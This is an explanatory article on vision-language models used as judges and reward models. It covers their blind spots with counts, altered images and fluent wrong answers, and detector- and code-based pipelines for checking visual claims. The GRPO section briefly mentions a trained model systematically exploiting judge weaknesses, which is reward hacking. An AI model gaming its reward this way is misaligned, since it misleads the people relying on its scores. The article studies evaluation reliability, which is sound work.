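# Checking visual claims with detectors, zoom and code when vision-language judges miss errors

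## What vision-language judges do and where they miss errors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini models, as well as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, whose weights anyone can download. VLMs describe pictures and answer questions about them. They now also serve as judges, grading the output of other models in place of human graders, who are slow and expensive and do not always agree.

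Some vision-language judges receive an image, a question and another model's answer, and grade the answer. Others receive a text prompt and the image generated from it, and grade how well the image fits the prompt. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of the models being judged into errors about objects (what they are, how many, where), about attributes such as colour and shape, and about the scene, which includes spatial relations. It finds similar patterns in models that describe images and models that generate them, and traces both to common causes such as biased training data.

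An answer usually contains several claims. A claim is one statement about the image that can be true or false by itself, such as "there are three cups". A judge can accept a false claim, which is a miss, or reject a true one, which is a false alarm. Misses are more troublesome because nobody rechecks an answer that passed.

### From a verdict to a reward

A verdict can be a score (say, from 1 to 5), a preference between two answers, or a ranking of several. The simplest use of a judge is to pick the best of several answers. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a small open VLM write eight answers to each question of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, and let GPT-4o choose among them. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Gains like this give people good reason to rely on judges, which is partly why the judges' errors matter.

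When developers train another model on the scores, the judge becomes a reward model. In one common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a photo shows five cups, and of four answers two say "five" and two say "four". If the judge cannot tell the difference and gives every answer a 4, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the count. Suppose instead that the two wrong answers happen to read better, and the scores are 3 and 3 for "five", 5 and 5 for "four". The mean is 4 and the standard deviation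 1, so the correct answers get −1 and the wrong ones +1. Training now teaches the model to say "four". (If the model finds such weaknesses and exploits them systematically, the result is reward hacking.)

The judge and the trained model often make the same mistakes. Many open VLMs reuse one of a few ready-made image encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, and learn from overlapping collections of captioned web images. If the encoder drops a detail, or the training data create a wrong expectation, both models can fail on the same image, and the judge then confirms the trained model's error.

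### Images as patches

A VLM's encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, or patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part of the model works on these lists rather than on the pixels. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, so every picture becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Newer models allow more patches, and some let the number grow with the size of the image, but each patch takes computing time, so there is always some limit.

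The patches in this grid don't correspond to individual objects. A cup in the foreground covers many patches, while a row of distant cups may share a single one. To count objects, the model has to group patches into objects and count each one once, and the architecture has no dedicated step for that. Tiny objects are affected more directly, because after resizing, a road sign at the edge of a street scene may be a few pixels inside one patch, mixed with whatever surrounds it. The encoder records where each patch lies, so most of the information about spatial relations is available. But the model has to work out a relation such as "left of" from the positions of two groups of patches, and web captions seldom state such relations, so training gives it little practice.

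This explanation is plausible and probably right for tiny objects. For counts it turns out to be only part of the story.

### How often judges err

Li and colleagues built their benchmark to find the cases that judges get wrong. They had four small VLMs judge a large pool of answer pairs, in which one answer was known to be better, three times each in shuffled order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human annotators then removed mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which left 932. The team added 318 pairs from reasoning questions, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and people checked. Sixteen VLMs then judged the resulting 1,250 pairs five times each, with the majority deciding. Random guessing would score 50%.

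| Judge | Pairs about visual errors | Reasoning pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% |

Scores of 19% or 33% mean that the judge regularly picks the wrong answer, since a judge that could not detect the difference would guess and score near 50%. For Qwen2-VL-7B this is partly an artefact, because it was one of the four models used to select the pairs. But Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o mini were not used in the selection, and they fail on the same pairs. On randomly sampled pairs, by contrast, the Gemini models score above 95%. A judge can therefore do very well on average and still share blind spots with other models, including larger ones and ones from other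 companies.

Taking more votes from the same judge does not help much either. When Li and colleagues raised the number of votes from one to seven, GPT-4o's average score across the three kinds of task rose from 60.3% to 62.7%, while Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points between one vote and five. One would expect this if the errors were systematic rather than random.

Errors about whether an object is present account for 531 of the benchmark's 895 pairs that carry an error label; only 60 concern counts. Qwen2-VL-72B was wrong on 55.9% of the counting pairs and its 7B version on 74.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, citing error rates above 67% on object presence and recognition against 41.8% on reasoning. But they selected the perception pairs because small models failed on them and did not filter the reasoning pairs in that way, so some of the gap comes from the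 selection.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a broader benchmark, gives a similar impression of the judges of that period. It contains 5,211 expert-annotated comparisons in six domains, from general correctness to safety. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy.

Neither benchmark distinguishes judges that misperceive the image from judges that perceive it correctly but still accept a wrong answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference. It pairs a correct answer with a copy that changes one visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a spatial relation, and leaves the reasoning intact. The judge should prefer the original, and is also asked the underlying question directly, with no answer to grade. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose wrongly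 in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of comparisons it also failed the direct question, and in 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still chose wrongly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a VLM specialised in judging, these last two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. More than half of each model's errors came from trusting the text of the answer over the image.

The same judges did well when Park and colleagues corrupted the reasoning as well as the visual detail, with accuracy above 80%. A judge can reject clumsy reasoning without looking at the picture, but it has to look to catch one wrong number in a fluent answer. Training on such altered answers cut Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, which still leaves one comparison in seven wrong. Both judges are small, and stronger models may well be better at catching these errors.

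### Counting, and what the model expects to see

Counting tests show perception errors more plainly. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on images of triangles, squares and circles, with 1 to 20 of each type present. The shapes should have been easy to count because they were all the same size, never overlapped and had black outlines on a white canvas. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the exact number 60% of the time with one type of shape and 45% with three. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 44% to 23%. The abstract describes counting a single type as reliable, which seems inconsistent with a top score of 60%.

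The wrong answers were close, though. With one type of shape, the best model's counts were off by 4% on average. The model seems to estimate the quantity rather than count exactly. Seven of the eight models did worse when told to count the left and right halves separately and add the results. Small errors are a serious problem for a judge, since a false claim about a count is often off by one.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found a different failure: models often answer for the usual version of a familiar thing when the picture shows an altered one. They changed a single element in each picture, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, or removing a piece from a chessboard at the start of a game. All five models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered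 pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of subject and 2.12% on animal legs. In 75.70% of cases the models gave the answer that would have been right for the ordinary version.

Lost detail does not explain this well, since images at 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels gave nearly the same results. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the output of VLM image encoders, and it recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The encoders of the five tested models are not public, so this must have been done with open models, but it suggests that the extra leg often survives the encoder and gets lost in the language model, which learned from its training data that pumas have four. Removing the background, and with it much of what makes the subject recognisable, raised accuracy to 38.14%. Giving o4-mini tools raised its accuracy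 by only 1.9 points, and it used them on only 29.66% of the questions.

Five-legged pumas are rare in photographs, but image generators draw extra limbs and fingers often enough that a judge of generated images has to notice them. The generators also share the judges' bias toward the familiar. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If a judge with the same bias grades two attempts, one with four rings and one with five, it reports four rings in both and fails both, so the generator gets no credit for the correct picture.

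### What newer models have changed

Some of these figures are out of date, including the 60% ceiling for counting up to 20, which describes an earlier generation of models. Vo and colleagues added GPT-5 and Grok 4 to their test and saw the same bias, but the closest measurements for the models of 2026 come from other tests. The computer-vision company Roboflow updated its *Object Counting Benchmark* in November 2026. It tests exact counting in practical scenes, such as workers on a building site or capsules in a blister pack. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1%.

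The test set seems to be small, since the scores move in steps that would fit 74 images. At that size, 93% means about five wrong. The set covers ordinary subjects, so it is weak evidence about altered logos or animals. Scores also vary widely between models. Kimi K2.6 scores 56.8% and an experimental vision version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 46.0%. Cheap models are tempting as judges because training requires so many verdicts.

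Models have been slower to improve on harder visual tasks. In a comparison with children described in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best of the late-2025 models counted stacked 3D blocks correctly 20.5% of the time. Strong models are less prone than the small judges above to trusting text over the image, at least with scientific figures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.91 for resisting misleading input and GPT-5.2 a score of 0.81, whereas the small Phi-4 Multimodal repeated an altered caption that contradicted the figure in 95% of cases. When asked about blurred parts of figures in the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted that it was unsure 71% of the time, and no other model did so more than 19% of the time. A judge that cannot make something out will therefore usually give a verdict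 anyway, and that verdict will look no different from its others.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a narrower model that returns a box around each object it finds, with a class label ("cup") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A closed-vocabulary detector can find only a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever phrase the user types. A segmenter marks the exact pixels of each object instead of drawing a box. To count objects with a detector, one chooses a confidence threshold and counts the detections at or above it.

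Two numbers describe how good the result is. Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Take an invented photo with ten cups in it:

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Real cups among them | Precision | Recall | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 90% | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 7 |

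At a threshold of 0.3, the detector finds nearly every cup, but it also boxes a bowl and a reflection, and boxes one cup twice. At 0.5, every box is right, but three cups have no box. Both thresholds therefore lead to a false alarm on the correct claim "there are ten cups", and 0.5 leads to a miss on the wrong claim "there are seven", despite its perfect precision. The count is correct only at 0.4, and by luck, because two wrong boxes make up for two missing cups.

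Detectors also make mistakes, but they are useful for checking a judge because their errors have largely different sources. Most detectors are trained on boxes that people drew around objects, and they don't take the answer under review as input, so its fluency can't affect their output. The independence is only partial, since some open-vocabulary detectors, such as Google's OWL-ViT, build on the same kind of encoder as many VLMs. A detector also marks the location of each object it counts, while a judge's count is only a number. If a detector finds four legs on a dog that has five in the picture, anyone looking at the four boxes can see the leg it missed.

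## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing a tool for each

A detector can search a photo for cups but cannot check a whole paragraph about a café, so a pipeline must first split the paragraph into single claims and choose a tool for each. Most pipelines use a large language model (LLM) for both steps, since it can do them from the text alone. To check a generated image, the LLM splits the prompt instead, so each claim describes something the image should show.

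Take an invented answer about a photo: "Two women are sitting at a table with three cups. The cup on the left is red. The sign above the door says OPEN. One of them is waving because she wants to order." A reasonable split gives eight claims:

1. There are two women.
2. The women are sitting at a table.
3. There are three cups on the table.
4. The cup on the left is red.
5. There is a sign above the door.
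6. The sign above the door says OPEN.
7. One of the women is waving.
8. The waving woman wants to order.

### How a split goes wrong

Splitting claim 4 further, into "there is a cup", "a cup is on the left" and "a cup is red", would drop the condition that the same cup is both on the left and red. If the photo shows a white cup on the left and a red one on the right, all three fragments are true but the original claim is false. The check then accepts the answer and misses the error, even though no tool made a mistake.

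*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact. The claim must also be verifiable, possible to judge without the surrounding text, and complete enough to agree with the original statement. The cup fragments are minimal, but they leave out information needed to agree with the original. In practice, properties that have to belong to the same object should stay in one claim.

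Splitting methods differ considerably in how many claims they produce from the same text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison on written biographies in which one method produced 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. The difference matters if the final score is the share of claims that are true. An answer with one error among four claims scores 75%. If the LLM splits the correct parts further, giving eight claims in total, the same answer scores 87.5%.

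Each claim must also make sense without the rest of the answer. "One of them is waving" can't be checked by itself, so claim 7 above replaces "them" with "the women". *DnDScore* (2024) describes a two-step method for this, in which an LLM lists the ambiguities in a sentence and then rewrites the sentence to remove them. But the LLM may also correct errors as it rewrites. If an answer gives a puma five legs, the LLM may well write four, and the error disappears before any tool checks the picture. To avoid this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which compares text with text, has the LLM copy claims word for word, but this leaves ambiguous words like "them" in place. A sensible compromise is to store the original words next to the rewritten claim, so that a person or a program can compare the two.

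*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims GPT-4.1 produced when splitting answers with claims written by people on 300 samples. For images, GPT-4.1 covered 96% of the human claims with little repetition. The missing 4% go unchecked. When Yang and colleagues removed the splitting step from their pipeline, its score on image descriptions fell from 82.95 to 75.02, a larger drop than from removing any other part they tested. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the benchmark scores single claims and a checker that is given only the whole answer cannot identify which one is wrong.

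### Woodpecker

Three pipelines from 2023 and 2024 established the approach. The models inside them are obsolete, but later systems have kept much of their design. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, set out to correct answers as well as check them, in five stages:

1. An LLM (GPT-3.5-turbo) lists the concrete objects that the answer mentions. For the café these are woman, table, cup, sign and door.
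2. A fixed template asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. The LLM adds questions about attributes, such as "What color is the cup?"
3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, answers the template questions. BLIP-2, an early VLM, answers the others.
4. A fixed template turns the detector's counts into statements about the image, such as "There are 2 cups", and a separate model turns the questions and answers about attributes into statements too. The pipeline collects them all with the boxes of the objects.
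5. The LLM compares these statements with the original answer, rewrites whatever conflicts with them, and adds the boxes as evidence.

Woodpecker collects facts about the objects and has an LLM compare the answer with them, without first splitting the answer into claims. As a result, it doesn't check statements that prompted no question. It also prompts the LLM to ignore anything the answer marks as uncertain with words like "maybe" or "likely", so an answer that hedged every sentence would pass unchanged.

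Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photo. They used 50 photos with six questions each, half of them about objects that were present. Four VLMs of 2023 started with accuracies between 54.67% and 86.00%, and after correction all four landed between 85.33% and 87.67%. The likely reason for this convergence is that the corrected answers are really the detector's answers, whichever model wrote the original. Weak models therefore gained enormously, while LLaVA, the best of them, gained 1.67 points, or five questions out of 300. LLaVA had recognised 126 of the 150 objects that were present, and after correction the figure was 118. (Absent objects chosen to be more tempting, such as ones that often appear alongside those in the photo, left LLaVA more errors to fix, and it gained 4 to 7 points.)

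On another benchmark, MME, the tools helped much more with counts than with positions. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a category is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. The maximum is 200, and a model that always says "yes" gets 50. On counts, Woodpecker raised LLaVA from 95 to 160 and MiniGPT-4 from 61.67 to 163.33. On positions, it raised LLaVA only from 53.33 to 55 and Otter from 50 to 51.67. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 was poor at positions and that the LLM could not work them out from the coordinates of the boxes. They also ran the parts separately and found that the detector accounted for most of the gain on existence and counts, and BLIP-2 for the gain on colour.

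### UNIHD and MHaluBench

Woodpecker had two tools, a detector and a VLM, and used the VLM for anything the detector couldn't handle. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced UNIHD, a pipeline with more tools and a step that chooses among them. UNIHD gives a verdict on each claim without changing the answer.

A VLM, either GPT-4V or Gemini, first extracts the claims. For each claim, it then writes a query to every tool that could help and "none" for the others. For a claim about the colour of an athlete's uniform, it writes the search terms "athlete" and "uniform" for Grounding DINO, and the question "What color is the uniform of the athlete on the right side?" The same VLM answers questions about attributes, which here include positions and actions. MAERec reads text in the image, such as signs and labels, and a Google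 search covers facts that can't be checked from an image, such as where a soft drink was invented. The tools run in parallel. The VLM then receives the image, the claims and all the evidence, and marks each claim as hallucinated or not, with a reason.

To test this, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench, which has 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 generated images. Three annotators labelled the claims, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison was with a "self-check", in which the same VLM reasons step by step about each claim without tools. The main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for false claims and the F1 for true ones. The results with GPT-4V were:

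| Checker | Task | Macro-F1 | False claims accepted (misses) | True claims rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, no examples in the prompt | Descriptions and answers | 75.0 | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| Self-check, two examples | Descriptions and answers | 79.1 | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| UNIHD | Descriptions and answers | 81.6 | 14.7% | 22.3% |
| Self-check, no examples in the prompt | Generated images | 75.5 | 40.5% | 7.5% |
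| Self-check, two examples | Generated images | 80.7 | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| UNIHD | Generated images | 85.8 | 13.3% | 15.0% |

The tools reduced misses by about a quarter for descriptions and by almost half for generated images, but false alarms rose slightly in both cases. For descriptions, adding two worked examples to the prompt improved macro-F1 by 4.1 points, and adding a detector, a text reader and a search engine improved it by another 2.6.

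The gains came mostly from claims about text and facts. Attribute claims barely improved, as one would expect when the same VLM supplies the evidence and judges the claim. Chen and colleagues show one case in which GPT-4V followed incorrect evidence from a tool, and another in which it kept its original judgment despite correct evidence. The experiments used claims supplied with the benchmark, so they don't show how UNIHD performs when it has to split answers into claims itself.

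### Pelican

Neither pipeline had a reliable way to keep track of which cup a claim was about. *Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) addresses this with a table of detected objects. Pelican, which uses GPT-4o as its LLM, merges the question and answer into one claim, lists the physical objects in it, and has detectors search for them. Each object found gets a row in the table with its name and the position and size of its box.

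The LLM then breaks the claim into predicates, which are short formal statements such as Exists, Count, Color or Position, each with a question attached. If the claim is about a particular object, the LLM creates a variable for it. For "the cup on the left is red", it could select the leftmost cup, call it `left_cup`, and ask for the colour of `left_cup`. Next, the LLM writes Python code to answer each question. Following Pelican's conventions, the code for the cup might look like this:

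```
cups = table_objects[table_objects["object"] == "cup"]
left_cup = min(cups["box"], key=lambda box: box[0])
print(grounded_vqa(image, "What color is the cup?", left_cup))
```

The first line takes all the cups from the table. The second keeps the box whose centre is furthest to the left, and the third runs a VLM, LLaVA-1.6, on that box alone, so the red cup on the right can no longer make the claim true. Each question also comes with the answers to the earlier ones, so if the picture contains several cars, the code for finding "the colour of the car" can go through all of them. GPT-4o then uses the questions and answers to judge whether the claim is correct, and rewrites it if it is not.

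The headline result comes from MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 open-ended questions. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human answer and a list of the objects in the image, and gives it up to 6 points. An answer with fewer than 3 counts as hallucinated. Sahu and colleagues corrected the answers of five VLMs. Converted from rates into numbers of answers, the results are:

| Model that wrote the answers | Hallucinated before, of 96 | Hallucinated after | Relative drop |
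|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 71 | 48 | 32% |
| InstructBLIP | 63 | 49 | 22% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 62 | 49 | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59 | 50 | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 39 | 36 | 8% |

The drop for LLaVA-1.6, the strongest of the five, is three answers, which could easily be chance, and its average score fell from 3.24 to 3.04. Sahu and colleagues also report 27% fewer hallucinations than Volcano-13B, a VLM trained to criticise and revise its own answers. But that figure compares Pelican's corrections of LLaVA-1.6 with Volcano, which is based on LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-1.5's answers, Pelican's hallucination rate is 0.52, the same as Volcano-13B's.

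The case for Pelican is stronger on questions about object positions, where Woodpecker had hardly improved scores. Pelican raised LLaVA-1.6's MME position score from 138 to 178, with the help of a small function that compares the bounding boxes of two objects.

Sahu and colleagues also removed parts of Pelican and reran it on LLaVA-1.5's answers. Without variables, the position score fell from 122 to 98, but colour rose from 140 to 160, so the total over four categories fell only from 590 to 576. When they also stopped passing on earlier answers, the total fell to 485, with nearly all of the drop in colour. On MMHal-Bench, the same changes made a difference of at most three answers. The variables seem to help with positions, but sharing earlier answers mattered more to the total.

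One failure in the paper shows a drawback of splitting. LLaVA-1.5 had correctly answered that a wooden stool, with a vase and a red flower on it, was on the left. Pelican split this answer into eight predicates. Seven of the eight results were at least harmless, but one placed the vase on a table, probably because a tool mistook the stool for a table. Pelican then rejected the claim and wrongly put the stool on the right in its rewrite. If every check is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight checks are right only 66% of the time. A pipeline that rejects an answer over one failed claim will therefore reject more correct answers the more finely it splits them.

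### Pelican's rule for choosing a detector

Pelican uses YOLOv9, a closed-vocabulary detector, for the classes YOLOv9 covers, and Grounding DINO for everything else. Sahu and colleagues found that YOLOv9 was reliable on its classes, while Grounding DINO could find unusual objects but also reported some that were not there, such as a pillow. If YOLOv9 covers a class but doesn't detect the object, Pelican treats the object as absent and does not check with Grounding DINO.

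The name of an object thus influences which kind of error to expect. "Cup" is one of YOLOv9's classes, so the likely error is a false alarm, where YOLOv9 overlooks a tiny cup that is really there. Claims about pillows go to Grounding DINO because YOLOv9 has no "pillow" class, and the likely error is a miss, where Grounding DINO detects a pillow that isn't there. Detection also failed in some cases because the LLM shortened an object's name. It sometimes changed "sports ball", a YOLOv9 class, to "ball", and it changed "bath towel", which Grounding DINO could find, to "towel", which it could not.

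To filter out false detections, Pelican can show the contents of a box to LLaVA-1.6, ask whether the object is there, and drop the detection if the answer is no. This is simple, but it makes the check rely on a VLM's perception, which the check was meant to avoid. A VLM that expects a pillow on a sofa may confirm one that isn't there, or may reject a correct detection of something unusual. Cropping to the box helps a little because it removes some of the surroundings that create such expectations. In the tests on LLaVA-1.6's own answers, the same model would be making the claim and confirming the evidence for it. The filter also can't recover objects that the detector missed. Sahu and colleagues' appendix mentions the filter only for one benchmark, GAVIE, so Pelican's other results may not depend on it, though its colour answers come from LLaVA-1.6 with or without the filter.

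### What has replaced them

By 2026, VLMs had caught up with the older tools. In *Kestrel*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran Woodpecker on two newer open models, replacing every part except the visual check with Qwen3-VL. Woodpecker had once raised LLaVA's score over the four MME categories from 421.67 to 565, but it left Qwen3-VL's score unchanged at 731.66 and lowered InternVL3.5's from 743.33 to 715.01.

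Kestrel, a successor to Woodpecker, sorts claims into existence, count, colour and position. It uses SAM3, a segmenter that marks every object matching a phrase, and code turns the result into a line of text for each claim, such as the number of objects found. For colour claims, a VLM describes an enlarged crop instead. A VLM then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and must cite that evidence. Kestrel changes the answer only if the evidence against it is strong, and otherwise gathers more, for up to three rounds. On MME, it scored 760.00 with Qwen3-VL and 763.34 with InternVL3.5. The gains are modest in absolute terms. Each category has only 60 questions, so Qwen3-VL's 28-point gain amounts to about six corrected answers.

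An experiment on POPE helps explain Kestrel's improvement. Qwen3-VL alone had an accuracy of 87.37%. Adding SAM3's output raised it to 87.50%, and repeated verification without SAM3 raised it to 87.58%. The full system reached 89.45%. A tool's raw output seems to help a VLM little unless it is turned into a statement the VLM can compare with a specific claim.

OmniHallu, the system of Yang and colleagues, is closer to UNIHD. A newer version of Grounding DINO checks objects, and three VLMs vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then gives the verdict based on their results. On image descriptions, OmniHallu reached a macro-F1 of 82.95, against 78.88 for UNIHD with GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5.2, OmniHallu scored 78.44, slightly below UNIHD, so its lead on images comes from the stronger model and not from the vote. The self-check with GPT-4.1 scored 76.91 in the same tests,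 so UNIHD's tools still added about two points a model generation later. Relations were the hardest type of claim, and many of the remaining errors on images involved small or partly hidden objects.

Other recent methods check claims while the VLM is still generating, or do without outside tools. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses a small verifier to check each object as the VLM mentions it. If the mention looks unsupported, the system goes back, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the VLM continue. On one benchmark, this cut invented objects by 43.6% while keeping 99.6% of the real ones. *See It, Say It, Sorted* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning by comparing each step with a growing list of observations from the image. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses a single model to mark false claims about objects, attributes and relationships and grade how serious each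 one is. This is simpler than using a set of tools, but it again relies on one model's perception.

### Which claims the tools cover

Across these systems, the assignment of claims to tools has become fairly stable:

| Type of claim | Example | Usual tool | What stays uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a table" | Detector or segmenter | Objects hidden from view, and things without clear edges, such as fog |
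| Count | "There are three cups" | Number of boxes or marked objects | Piles and crowds in which objects cover each other, and vague words like "several" |
| Attribute | "The cup is red" | VLM shown a crop of the object | Matters of taste, such as "elegant" |
| Text | "The sign says OPEN" | Text reader, or a VLM | Blurred or cut-off writing |
| Position | "The sign is above the door" | Code that compares boxes | Depth, if only flat boxes are available, and "left" when the viewpoint is unclear |
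| Action | "One of the women is waving" | VLM, or a vote among several | Movement, since a still photo may not distinguish waving from holding up a hand |
| Intention | "The waving woman wants to order" | None | The intention itself |

Only claims about existence, count, text and position have tools that can work without a VLM's perception. For attributes and actions, the tool is usually another VLM, or the same one with an enlarged view. That can still help, but the errors are less independent. If three VLMs share a blind spot, a vote among them won't correct it, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. For simple colours, code could average the pixels inside a segmenter's outline, although shadows and coloured light would mislead it.

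None of these tools can check intention. They can confirm that the woman has her hand up and perhaps that a waiter is nearby, but both would also be true if she were greeting a friend. If the pipeline counts such a claim as false, it penalises a guess that may well be right. *DecMetrics* (2025) raises this problem for written answers that contain examples and hypotheticals. If the pipeline counts the claim as true, uncheckable statements can raise an answer's score. It is better to report unchecked claims separately and leave them out of the score. For the café answer, the pipeline would give verdicts on seven claims and list the eighth as unchecked.

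## Checking a count with a detector or segmenter

Checking the claim "there are three cups" with a detector takes six steps:

1. Name the class, by turning the noun in the claim into a search term that the detector knows ("cup").
2. Run the detector on the image.
3. Discard the boxes whose score is below the confidence threshold.
4. Remove duplicates, meaning extra boxes around the same object.
5. Count the boxes that remain.
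6. Compare the count with the claim.

The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS). The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, NMS deletes the one with the lower score. That is correct if both boxes surround the same cup, but if the deleted box surrounded a second cup just behind the first, the count will be one too low.

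The comparison in step 6 depends on the wording of the claim. "There are three cups" normally means exactly three, but "there is a cup on the table" is still true if there are four. "At least" claims are much easier to check, because the detector can miss some objects and still find enough. *TallyQA* (2018), a dataset of counting questions, separates simple questions, which a detector can answer alone, from those that also require identifying attributes or reasoning. For "there are three red cups", a VLM would have to check the colour in a crop of each cup before the program counts the red ones.

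### GroundCount

*GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a detector helps recent VLMs with counting. It used the counting questions from *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to provoke false statements about images. Each question proposes a number ("Are there 2 bowls in the image?"), and yes and no are correct equally often, so guessing scores 50%. A judge does a similar task when it accepts or rejects a count.

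The detector was YOLOv13x, a closed-vocabulary model. GroundCount drops detections that score below 0.5, assigns each remaining one to a cell of a three-by-three grid, and adds a list to the question with lines such as "bowl 1 lower-left: 0.95". The VLM then answers with both the image and the list. None of the models needs extra training for this. Chen and colleagues tried it with five open VLMs of at most 4 billion parameters:

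| Model | Without detections | With detections | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 81.3% | +6.6 |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 79.9% | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 75.6% | +6.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 74.9% | +7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 62.5% | −1.5 |
| YOLOv13x without a VLM | 72.8% | | |

The detector alone did better than three of the five VLMs. Ovis2.5 and the detector together did better than either did alone, which could not happen if both failed on the same images. The VLM must have corrected some of the detector's errors, perhaps on objects that YOLOv13x has no class for.

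The detector took about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 40 seconds for a VLM, depending on the model. The list also made some VLMs faster. Ovis2.5's average time fell from 10.0 to 7.8 seconds, and Molmo2's fell by 23%. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B had to check for two bowls, one partly hidden behind the other. It kept re-examining the image and never settled on an answer without the list, but with the list it confirmed both bowls and stopped.

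InternVL3.5-1B is the exception. Chen and colleagues suspect that the list disrupts how this model re-examines its reasoning. The list's format also seems to matter, because leaving out the confidence scores raised the model's accuracy by 4.8 points and leaving out the positions raised it by 4.4. Either change would put it above its score without detections. Confidence scores helped only Ovis2.5 (by 0.7 points). Positions helped Ovis2.5 and Molmo2 and hurt the other three. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models can use positions, but Molmo2 had the second-lowest counting score of the five without detections. None of their variants gives the VLM just the total ("the detector found 2 bowls"), which is roughly what Kestrel does and would be the obvious next test.

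They also tried building the detector into Ovis2.5 by feeding the detector's internal features directly into the VLM's. The best version reached 78.0%, or 78.2% when combined with the list. Both are below the 81.3% from the list alone, and both require training.

PhD also has questions preceded by a description that contradicts the image. On these, the five VLMs' counting accuracy fell to between 33.1% and 53.3%. This is perhaps more worrying for a judge than the plain scores, because a judge reading a fluent wrong answer is also given a false description of the image. The detector doesn't take the description as input, so its count stays the same. But Chen and colleagues report the gains from detections only for questions without such a description, so we don't know whether a VLM given both would follow the list of detections or the false description.

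### Test images from the detector's training data

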